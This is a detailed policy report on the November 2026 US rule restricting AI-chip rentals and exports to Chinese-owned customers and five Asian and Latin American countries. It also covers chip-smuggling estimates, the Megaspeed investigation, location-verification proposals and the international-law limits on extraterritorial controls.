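The Bureau of Industry and Security applied the control to both direct and indirect access, so an operator cannot avoid it by renting to a reseller in Dubai that it knows is serving a Chinese company. Data centers, chip factories abroad and exporters must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. A cloud company must keep checking, because a Chinese company may later buy a customer that was Japanese when it signed its contract.

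#### The threshold

Computing power becomes significant above a total of 12 million TPP. In H100s, this is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758

Servers containing that many chips would cost about $28 million at the price used above. If each chip had twice the H100's performance, about 380 would be enough to reach the threshold.

The threshold is far below what a leading developer needs to train a model. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the diffusion rule's threshold for controlling model weights. A developer would need about 32,000 H100s to finish in three months. But BIS also wants to limit Chinese companies' ability to run advanced models, which requires fewer chips. A low threshold also makes it harder to assemble a large cluster from small rentals.

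A Chinese company could still rent 750 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. This would work better for running models than for training them, because each site can serve different users on its own, while the chips training one large model have to exchange data constantly.

BIS adds up the computing power in "linked data centers" to stop a single operator from dividing a large rental among its own buildings. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Most large cloud companies run their sites in roughly this way, so the definition could cover a great many sites.

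It is less clear whether several customers are counted separately or together. The explanation from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers to computing power provided to "an entity", which suggests a separate count for each customer. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as applying to power provided to "companies", which suggests a combined count. An operator with two unrelated Chinese customers, each renting 500 H100s, would be below the threshold if they are counted separately and above it if they are counted together. The firm considers the threshold and the counting method key issues for companies to raise with BIS.

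#### Foreign-made machines and second-hand chips

The *de minimis* rule, which normally exempts foreign products containing little American content, does not apply here. Under that rule, a European manufacturer could ship a supercomputer with American chips making up 15% of its value to most countries without considering American law. It now needs a licence if it knows the machine will go to a data center that serves the listed customers above the threshold.

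According to Morrison Foerster, the control also applies when a later owner changes how the chips are used, even if that owner took no part in the original sale. A company that bought used servers from a bankrupt competitor would therefore need a licence before renting them to a Chinese customer on this scale, even if it had never dealt with Nvidia or signed an American certificate.

#### The exception for recommendation systems

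This control requires no licence for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each person sees. BIS judged that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. Garekar says businesses such as the online retailer Sea Limited and TikTok's local operations could benefit.

The exception covers a large commercial use of AI chips that has little to do with weapons or espionage. However, a chip used to rank videos can also train a language model, so an operator relying on the exception needs to know what its customer is running as well as who owns the customer. Cloud customers often regard what they run as confidential.

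### An operator with two linked sites

Suppose a Japanese company runs data centers in Tokyo and Osaka, each with 2,000 H100s, and manages them as one system. It bought the chips in 2024 without needing an American licence. One of its customers is the Tokyo games studio with a parent in Shenzhen, which rents 500 chips in Tokyo and 300 in Osaka to develop a language model.

| Site | H100s rented | TPP |
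|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 500 | 7.9 million |
| Osaka | 300 | 4.7 million |
| Both | 800 | 12.7 million |

Neither rental reaches the threshold alone, but the two together exceed it because the sites are linked. If the studio signed the contract in December 2026, the operator would need a licence before providing the service. It could avoid the requirement by renting out no more than 758 chips, which means 42 fewer for the studio.

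The operator might instead run the two sites as separate systems that share no work or data. Each site would then be below the threshold. But the operator would lose the advantages of a linked network for all its customers, and it would have to show that the separation was real.

The studio's contract also affects the operator's suppliers. The operator might order another 1,000 H100s for Osaka, to be used only by Japanese hospitals. BIS describes the control as applying when the data center will provide significant computing power to a listed customer, regardless of which customer will use the new chips. A supplier that knew about the studio would therefore seem to need a licence for the whole order. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computers that serve such customers from the rest.

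Even if BIS refuses no licences, many operators may stop serving Chinese-owned customers or keep them well below the threshold. The studio brings in revenue from 800 chips, but keeping it as a customer could delay deliveries for a system of 4,000 chips.

### Licences for five countries

Second, any company that exports or reexports advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transfers them within one of those countries, now needs a licence, regardless of who the buyer's customers are. Unlike the control on data centers, this requirement has no threshold. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

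A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips in these countries without a licence, as long as the seller reports the transactions. The reports are due monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. If Microsoft and a Malaysian company each built a data center in Johor to the same design, a supplier could deliver 10,000 H100s to Microsoft and report the sale, but would need a licence to deliver them to the Malaysian company. Garekar expects a two-tier market in Singapore, with strict licensing for local and other non-American operators.

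The exclusion applies only to the five-country requirement. The data center control would still apply to Microsoft if it rented more than 12 million TPP in Johor to Alibaba.

One security argument for treating American companies differently is that they have staff and assets in the United States, so the government can punish them more easily than it can punish a company based in Johor. But this is true to some degree of any multinational company with a large American business. Britain and Japan have strict export controls, yet a British or Japanese cloud company needs a licence in Malaysia even if it has never had a Chinese customer. The exclusion therefore gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage over competitors from allied countries, whether or not officials intended one.

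The rule also makes it harder for some companies to have their own chips made. Designers in places that face a licence requirement now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption that their advanced processors are controlled data center chips. For example, a Singaporean company that designs a processor for cars may find it harder to convince TSMC that the chip is not meant for AI.

### The warning to governments

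Most of the rule addresses companies, but one passage is about countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that Commerce would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and would consider requiring licences for chips going there, lowering their standing in the American export control system, or imposing import restrictions. Commerce would also consider measures against the foreign companies and individuals involved, such as placing them on the Entity List.

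Import restrictions would affect much more than the supply of chips. Malaysia and Thailand sell large quantities of electronics to the United States, so restricting those goods could hurt factories and workers with no connection to AI. The threat could also work on a country that had found another source of chips, as long as it still wanted to sell to Americans. It relies on the size of the American market as well as on control of a hub.

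The summary of the rule does not define tolerating evasion. A government might have to prosecute smugglers, share customs records or pass its own law, and Washington has left itself free to decide. This uncertainty pressures governments to do more than the minimum, but also makes it hard for them to know when they have done enough.

### When the duties begin

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day BIS published it. Shipments to the five countries have needed licences since then, though some that were already on their way could qualify for a 30-day grace period. The control on data centers applies from the same date to new supplies and new changes of use.

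Data centers that were already providing significant computing power to the listed customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue doing so. Applying by that date is not enough, so operators depend on how quickly BIS decides. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

Garekar wrongly reported that the rule would take effect 90 days after publication, as did Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). A supplier that relied on either report and shipped servers to a Thai-owned company in December without a licence could face the penalties described above. Stan correctly limited the 90 days to data centers that already had such customers.

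The Bureau of Industry and Security says an operator that misses the February deadline may "face future export restrictions". This suggests that the main sanction would be losing access to new chips, at least for services that began before the rule.

The legal status of those earlier services is disputed. The rule makes a series of assertions about past data center projects that gave Chinese-owned companies remote access, and Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "contestable." Operators could reply that they relied on BIS's opinions from 2009 and 2014. If BIS later treated companies that followed its published advice as offenders, they would have a strong complaint, and others would have less reason to trust its advice.

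### How the design differs from that of 2025

| | Diffusion rule, January 2025 | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to buy chips | Every country, with many exceptions | Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and five more countries |
| Fixed limits on quantity | Country allocations and company ceilings | None |
| Small orders | About 1,700 H100s a year without a licence | No special treatment |
| Renting to Chinese-owned companies | Restricted mainly for the largest training runs | Licence above about 760 H100s, with an exception for recommendation systems |
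| Security of buildings and staff | A published list for approved data centers | No published list |
| Model weights | Licence for the most advanced closed models | No control |
| Companies with the easiest access | Those from the United States and 18 allies | In the five countries, those from the United States |

For most countries the new rule is much lighter. A Polish or Indian company that has no large customers from the embargoed countries can order 100,000 chips without posting guards or keeping former Huawei employees away from its servers.

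A Malaysian company that wants only a small order of chips is worse off on paper than it would have been under the diffusion rule, because it has lost the exception for small orders and needs permission for even its first chip. A company that wants a large order might do better, because no cap prevents BIS from approving 500,000 chips. But it must now apply without a published list of security standards that would earn approval.

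Before the rule was published, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* called the plan a "cut-down AI diffusion rule". This describes the controls on sales well, but the new rule is stricter on rentals. The 2025 diffusion rule did not restrict most rentals to civilian Chinese companies, whereas large rentals now need a licence. The new control also has no domestic counterpart, although BIS said in January 2025 that it would match any ban on such services abroad with equivalent restrictions at home.

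The control on data centers is still global regulation by the tests set out earlier, though of a narrow kind. It applies a published threshold to operators in nearly every country, limits which customers they may serve without permission, and did not require their governments' consent. But it governs only Chinese and other embargoed companies' access to computing power. It does not try to set how much AI infrastructure each country can have, as the United States attempted to do in 2025.

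Views of the rule in its first weeks have depended largely on whether people focused on its purpose or its side effects. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that it would help keep chips "out of ill-intentioned hands" and protect the American lead in AI. Garekar thought it could "snuff out" South-East Asia's data center boom. That would probably require BIS to refuse or delay many licences, since American cloud companies can keep importing chips. A boom led by those companies would still be bad for local firms that had hoped to compete with them.

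The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which surprised a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Stan quotes the fellow as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS staff still have to answer operators' questions about linked data centers and decide their applications, many of them before the February deadline.

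## Can the United States tell whether foreign companies obey?

American officials can uncover some large breaches, often long after the chips have moved, but they cannot measure how many companies disobey. The high end of the most detailed estimate of smuggling into China is more than five times the low end, and the estimate covers only chips physically moved into the country. A data center that breaks the November 2026 rule by renting too much computing power to a Chinese-owned customer is harder to catch because its chips stay where they are supposed to be.

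### How BIS looks for breaches

BIS looks for diversion using trade and licensing records, intelligence reports, tips from industry, companies' disclosures, and inspections abroad, called end-use checks. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explained why these methods are struggling. Most AI chips are made outside the United States, so American customs officers never see them. A chip may also pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and smugglers can divert it at any of those sales. Feldgoise says BIS can realistically hope to break up large smuggling rings but not to stop all smuggling.

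Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that American authorities secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments they thought were likely to be diverted.

BIS has little money for this work. According to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Washington think tank CNAS, the bureau's whole budget was $191 million in 2025, of which only about $55 million went to enforcement, and the White House wanted $313 million for 2026. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably profited by $140 million from three reported cases. The bureau has still faced a proposal to cut its budget, which drew a bipartisan outcry, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*.

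The government has tried to make up for this with harsher punishment. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* says that fines are rising while official training and outreach have slowed, and Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, also found Commerce engaging less with industry. Larger fines may deter companies, but BIS depends on those companies for tips and disclosures, and less contact could leave it with less information.

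Since the repeal of the diffusion rule, BIS also has no licence applications to check for sales to most countries, though it does for the five it added in November 2026.

### How many chips have reached China?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100 equivalents of computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with 90% confidence that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. One H100 equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power. Even the low end is almost six times what the diffusion rule would have allocated to one country for three years.

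Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the number of smuggled chips using evidence from both ends of the trade. It first added up public allegations about chips leaving legitimate supply chains, which came to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. It lowered this total to account for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have arrived, then scaled it up to account for unnoticed smuggling, which gave a median estimate of 530,000.

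For the other end of the range, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell. It assumed between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, and mostly between about 200 and 12,000 chips per seller per year. After it allowed for buyers who bypass these sellers, the median estimate was 700,000 chips. The final estimate combines both estimates, with more weight on the first.

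The biggest unknown is how much smuggling comes to light:

total smuggled = amount detected ÷ share detected

If 150,000 H100 equivalents from the known cases reached China, the total number smuggled there depends on what share of smuggling investigators and journalists find. The total is about 190,000 if they find 80%, 600,000 if they find 25%, and 1.5 million if they find 10%. Epoch AI used 25% as its central guess, partly because that is roughly the detection rate for tax evasion, though chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect. Epoch AI gives its range for the detection rate as 10% to 80% in one place and 10% to 60% in another.

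Other estimates are similar. CNAS estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024, but thought that anything from 10,000 to several hundred thousand was possible. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, and all three rely on many of the same news reports.

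Customs data provide a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $300,000 for a server with eight H100s, the difference would pay for about 85,000 chips. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, for example when goods pass through a third country, so the gap does not prove smuggling. But one would expect such a gap if exporters in Malaysia hid the servers and importers in China, where selling such chips is legal, did not.

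Counts based only on chips mentioned in public documents are tiny. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research organisation C4ADS, found 56 restricted Nvidia chips in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in all, to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Kondi writes that these findings almost certainly understate the true volume. At the other extreme, in November 2026 the Tom's Hardware article *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* reported analysts' claims of smuggling on that scale. Because many smuggled chips are faster than an H100, 1.5 million of them would probably exceed the top of Epoch AI's range.

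These totals exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice that was generally legal until November 2026. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Much of what might look like disobedience was therefore legal.

### What prosecutors have alleged

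Two cases account for about 90% of the volume in Epoch AI's list of allegations.

| Case | H100 equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 141,000 | US criminal charges |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | Press reports of missing chips; the company denies smuggling |
| Aperia | 10,000 | Criminal case in Singapore; its chief executive has pleaded not guilty |
| Hao Global | 1,800 | Plea deal |
| Eight smaller cases | 16,500 | Charges and press reports |

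In the largest case, prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, in March 2026. They allege that he and others sent servers worth $2.5 billion to a company that passed most of them on to China. According to Epoch AI, the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, all from April and May 2025.

Grunewald notes that the reported buyer, a firm in Bangkok, would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity to run the servers, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. No secret intelligence was needed to spot this warning sign. In most such cases, he writes, a little-known company orders far more chips than it has an obvious use for and gets them anyway. BIS and suppliers could therefore catch some diversion before delivery by asking where a buyer plans to run its servers.

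### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It installed servers in South-East Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. US authorities are examining whether it also sent chips to China.

The Commerce and Justice Departments described their investigation of Megaspeed in a joint statement on 16 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), Commerce opened the case after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped supplying the company. Also in June, American agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its then chief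 executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The evidence that chips are missing comes from Nvidia's audit in late 2025, which the US government requested. Nvidia found about 86,000 chips but could not find the other 50,000. It told officials it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers, according to Grunewald. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many it had found there. If Nvidia is right, the total in Epoch AI's list of allegations falls from about 280,000 H100 equivalents to 170,000. Epoch AI had allowed for the possibility that no chips were missing.

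Megaspeed denies smuggling and says its business is lawful. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that the company has announced an audit of its own stock. Singapore's police looked into suspected false declarations about server purchases and found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence. However, they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information about her role, and Singapore has barred her from returning. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

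In late November 2026 Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026). The listing restricts the company's access to American technology, but it is an administrative decision and does not establish that Megaspeed smuggled anything. Commerce listed the company about two years after opening the case and more than a year after Nvidia stopped selling to it.

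Officials may also need to establish who owns the company, which they cannot learn by counting its chips. Since November 2023, any company with a Chinese parent has needed a licence for these chips wherever it operates. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent were in China, its purchases after that date would have required American permission even if every chip had stayed in Malaysia. Kondi describes a web of owners that may have ties to China. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money with Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral, but the loan alone would not make Alibaba its parent company.

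### Were Chinese subsidiaries abroad covered all along?

For about a year, it was unclear whether BIS still enforced that ownership rule. The diffusion rule had absorbed part of it, and Commerce then stopped enforcing the diffusion rule. A supplier selling to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could conclude that the requirement had lapsed.

BIS rejected that reading in its guidance of 31 May 2026. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) explain in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the bureau reasoned that the requirement predated the diffusion rule. The non-enforcement policy therefore covered AI chips only when neither the buyer's headquarters nor its ultimate parent was in China or another listed country. GAO's decision that month on the non-enforcement order had added to the confusion.

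*Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, treats the guidance as an admission of failure. It argues that Commerce left a loophole open for over a year, that American firms may have sold an unknown number of chips through it, and that Congress should investigate. It also objects to BIS letting genuine data center operators keep using chips they already had, and calls on the department to start revoking Chinese firms' access to chips bought unlawfully.

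The officials have the better legal argument. FDD presents the requirement as part of the diffusion rule, but the requirement dates from 2023. A promise not to enforce new duties need not suspend old ones. FDD's evidence of illegal sales is also indirect. It cites a surge in orders from South-East Asia, which a boom in data center construction would also produce.

FDD's argument about the effect on compliance is stronger. The press release of May 2025 did not mention the exception that BIS described a year later. Prosecutors might struggle to show that a company wilfully broke a rule whose status was so unclear. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, notes in *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* that the guidance referred companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations. Such reports may be the best way for BIS to learn how many of these sales took place. The smuggling estimates do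 not include these sales, because the chips never entered China.

### Checking where a chip is

The proposal with the most support in Congress would require exporters to make sure that officials can check a chip's location after the sale. The simplest version uses the signal timing that BIS suggested in 2025 for data centers under the diffusion rule. If a trusted server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away:

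10 ms × 200 km per ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The nearest part of China is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be in China. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because either distance or a congested network can cause it. A chip that is switched off does not reply. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be, but a slow or missing reply only gives investigators a reason to check.

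IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found electronic location checks feasible and fairly cheap, because they may need only software. The CSET researchers compared these checks with in-person, postal and video inspections and with stock management tools. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only in-person inspections and signal timing, an electronic location check, met these requirements. Tavenner reports that the researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did. These results come from a model, and the researchers say signal timing has serious limitations. They would keep inspections for following up leads.

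Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require such checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. That version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), would give Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Commerce could choose from several mechanisms, including signal timing and periodic inspections. In mid-November, Congress was considering the act and two other chip security bills for the annual defence bill, and negotiators expected to release a final text in December.

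The wording leaves two gaps. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise visits, so a company could prepare for them. The requirement applies when someone exports, reexports or transfers a chip, so it would also seem to miss chips already installed abroad until they next changed hands.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking is feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment on his account.

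Nvidia already has some of the technology. In December 2025 it announced a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in, Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports. Dille's *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (2026) reports that the company also expanded its export control programmes on 30 November 2026. But using the monitoring tool is voluntary, so the customers officials most want to check, such as smugglers, can decline to use it.

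Security and trust are harder to resolve than cost. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) warns that a tracking mechanism gives hackers something new to attack, and says that putting the act in the defence bill has stifled debate. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether foreign buyers would still trust American technology. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that the checks need not enable surveillance and that BIS could approve more exports if it could see where chips went. Any gain for buyers would depend on BIS loosening its licensing, which the quoted text does not require.

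Even a perfect location check would do little to enforce the November 2026 rule on rentals, because a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. To enforce the rule, BIS needs contracts, ownership records and measurements of how much computing power each customer uses, and the operator holds most of these.

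### Why the host government matters

American agents have no police powers in Singapore or Malaysia. They need the host government's cooperation to search a warehouse there, as when Singaporean officers joined the Megaspeed inspection. BIS can threaten to stop exports to a company that refuses a visit, but the threat does little to deter a front company that already has its chips and plans to disappear.

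Local customs officers can also stop a shipment before it leaves. Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025, under pressure from Washington. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a cargo whose paperwork falsely listed the servers as electric components bound for another Asian country. Malaysia stopped it under its own controls, which American officers could not have done. The cargo was worth about 0.4% of the gap between the Malaysian and Chinese trade figures.

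A host government enforces its own law, which may allow what American export rules forbid. Singapore's police investigated whether people had made false declarations about servers, not whether they had broken those rules. A company that describes its purchases truthfully and then breaches an American licence requirement may have committed no offence in Singapore.

Foreign investigators also need help from the United States, because the seller's records and staff are often there. According to Garekar, Singapore's home affairs ministry says that the Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially over Super Micro.

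## Can other governments refuse American chip rules?

Other governments can refuse to enforce American chip rules and forbid their companies to obey them, but they cannot make an American company deliver chips. In 1982 European governments openly defied an American export control and won, but they had advantages that most buyers of AI chips lack. Since January 2025 most governments have complied, bargained or changed their own laws, and at least one is negotiating to install Chinese equipment.

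### What international law allows

International lawyers distinguish a state's power to make rules from its power to enforce them. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission, but the court left states much more freedom to decide what their own laws cover. The common view today is that a law about conduct abroad still needs a genuine link to the state that makes it.

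| Link | What it allows | How far it supports the chip rules |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Rules for conduct inside the state | Covers exports from the United States, but not a sale from Taiwan to Malaysia |
| Nationality | Rules for the state's own citizens and companies | Covers Nvidia, but not TSMC or a Malaysian data center company |
| Effects | Rules for conduct abroad with direct and substantial effects at home | Hard to show for one server in Johor |
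| Protection | Rules against foreign threats to the state's security, such as spying | Best for chips that may reach China's armed forces |

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) bases its jurisdiction abroad on the product, which is not one of the usual grounds for jurisdiction in international law. International law gives people, companies, ships and aircraft a nationality, but not chips. American officials can reply that a buyer accepts the conditions when it accepts the goods. This acceptance may bind the buyer, but a company cannot consent on behalf of its government.

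The protective principle is therefore the best legal argument for the controls, but it supports some of them better than others. A licence requirement for large rentals to Chinese-owned companies has a plausible connection to American security, while the connection is much weaker for a limit on how many chips Poland may import.

A government could establish that the chip rules violate customary international law and still gain little. American courts apply an act of Congress even if it conflicts with customary international law, and the Export Control Reform Act expressly covers foreign persons. The main penalty, barring a foreign company from buying American goods, is also easier to defend than the rule it enforces, because BIS acts on American territory and mostly instructs suppliers. A state is generally free to stop trading with another unless a treaty forbids it. In *Nicaragua v. United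 States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that the American trade embargo did not breach the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs, although it did breach a treaty between the two countries.

### The pipeline dispute of 1982

In 1981 the Soviet Union was preparing to build a pipeline about 4,500 km long to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European banks were lending money for it, and European companies had contracts to supply turbines and compressors. When Poland's communist government declared martial law that December, President Reagan blamed Moscow and stopped American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union.

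European factories could still make much of the equipment, some of it to General Electric's designs. On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence. The second part, which resembles the foreign direct product rule, applied even to contracts that companies had already signed and technology they had already paid for.

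The European Community protested formally in August. It argued that goods and technology have no nationality, and that possessing them did not put people abroad under American authority. Britain used its Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980 to forbid four companies from complying with the American controls, including John Brown Engineering, which made turbines in Scotland. France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver its compressors, and the first three left Le Havre by ship in late August. Italy and West Germany also supported their manufacturers.

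The Commerce Department responded with orders that cut the companies off from American oil and gas equipment and technology. Dresser's American parent also blocked the French company's access to a technical database in Pittsburgh, an early case of enforcement by cutting off remote access.

In September 1982 the president of the District Court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of a Houston company, to deliver 2,400 strings of ground sensors bound for the Soviet Union. Sensor Nederland had refused to deliver them because of the American ban. The president found that Sensor Nederland was a Dutch company, that the sale had no direct harmful effect inside the United States, and that the protective principle did not cover a foreign policy measure of this kind.

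Reagan lifted the ban on 13 November 1982, saying that the allies had agreed to a tougher common policy on trade with the Soviet bloc. France denied joining any such agreement. The Soviet Union finished the pipeline, and gas deliveries through it began in 1984.

The 1982 dispute shows that allied governments can defeat an American control, but Europe's position was unusually strong. Its companies were sellers that already had the designs, the factories and some of the critical parts, so their governments could order them to ship. A data center company in Malaysia is a buyer that needs new chips from Nvidia every few years, and the Malaysian government cannot obtain them by issuing an order. The nearest modern equivalent would be the Dutch government telling ASML, or Taiwan's government telling TSMC, to ignore American rules. But both companies depend on American suppliers, and Taiwan also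 depends on the United States for its defence.

### Blocking statutes

A blocking statute forbids people to obey a specified foreign law. The European Union adopted one in 1996 (Regulation 2271/96) against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It applies only to the foreign laws listed in its annex. European companies may not comply with those laws unless the Commission gives them permission. European courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on them, and a company harmed by the listed laws can sue for damages.

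The annex to the EU blocking statute does not list the Export Administration Regulations. If the Commission added the November 2026 rule, the statute would put pressure on European companies but not on BIS. Suppose a Chinese-owned customer asked a French operator with 10,000 H100s for 1,000 of them. The operator would break European law if it refused because of the American rule, but it could lose its supply of Nvidia chips if it agreed without an American licence.

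Experience with Iran suggests that companies facing conflicting American and local laws would follow the American ones. When the United States restored its sanctions in 2018, the EU used its blocking statute to forbid European companies to comply. Large European companies, including the oil company Total, left Iran anyway because they had more to lose in the United States.

Since December 2023, the EU has had a more direct tool, the Anti-Coercion Instrument. If the EU finds that a foreign government is using trade measures to force a policy choice on it, it can respond with tariffs or limit that country's access to European public contracts, which puts the cost on that country's exporters. But the EU would have to prove coercion to a large majority of its members, 10 of which the diffusion rule treated as close allies.

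### The security exception in trade law

Other governments have a clearer objection under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) generally prohibits export restrictions other than taxes, including restrictive licensing. Article I requires a member to treat all other members alike, but the diffusion rule plainly treated some groups of countries differently from others.

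The United States would rely on Article XXI. It allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including trade that supplies a military establishment and an "emergency in international relations". Washington holds that each member judges this for itself. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, holding that panels can check whether an emergency exists and whether the measure has a plausible connection to it.

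Under that test, controls aimed at the Chinese military would be easier to defend than a limit on chip exports to Portugal. A complaint would still be slow and probably ineffective. The WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing government can keep a ruling from taking legal force by appealing it. The United States did this after panels ruled against its steel tariffs in 2022. China began a complaint against the American chip controls in December 2022.

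### Protests and bargains over the diffusion rule

Foreign governments' responses to American chip rules fall into four groups, though some governments appear in more than one.

| Response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Compliance | Malaysia's trade minister tells data centers to follow the November 2026 rule |
| Bargaining | The EU, India, Singapore and the Gulf states seek better access to chips |
| Alignment of domestic law | Malaysia requires its own permits for exports of American AI chips |
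| Search for substitutes | A Brazilian state company negotiates to install Huawei equipment |

The European Commission objected on the day the Biden administration announced the diffusion rule. In *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, the two commissioners said they were concerned about the limits on some member states. They called Europe "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk", and looked forward to talking to the next administration. Unlike the protest of 1982, their statement did not claim that the United States was breaking international law.

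Members of the European Parliament were more concerned about the EU's own unity. They complained that the rule divided the single market into tiers and endangered a common approach to AI, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). They debated the rule with the Commission in February 2025 but had no resolution to vote on. Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's digital affairs minister, also opposed his country's exclusion while Poland held the rotating presidency of the EU Council.

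By the summer the EU was bargaining with Washington. In a joint trade statement that August, published by both the US Department of Commerce and the European Commission (2025), the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements "in line with those of the United States". Washington would try to make exports easier once those requirements were in place. At the server price used above, $40 billion would buy about 1.1 million H100s. CNAS's *What the U.S.-EU $40 Billion Chip Deal Means* (2025) points out that both pledges were provisional and left the amount and timing open. Even so, the EU offered to align its security rules with Washington's three months after Washington had stopped enforcing the rule the EU had complained about.

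India also chose negotiation. In a February 2025 joint statement, Prime Minister Modi and President Trump promised a plan for building large-scale American AI infrastructure in India, including ways to overcome obstacles to financing and powering it. The Gulf states offered investment and security commitments in return for chips.

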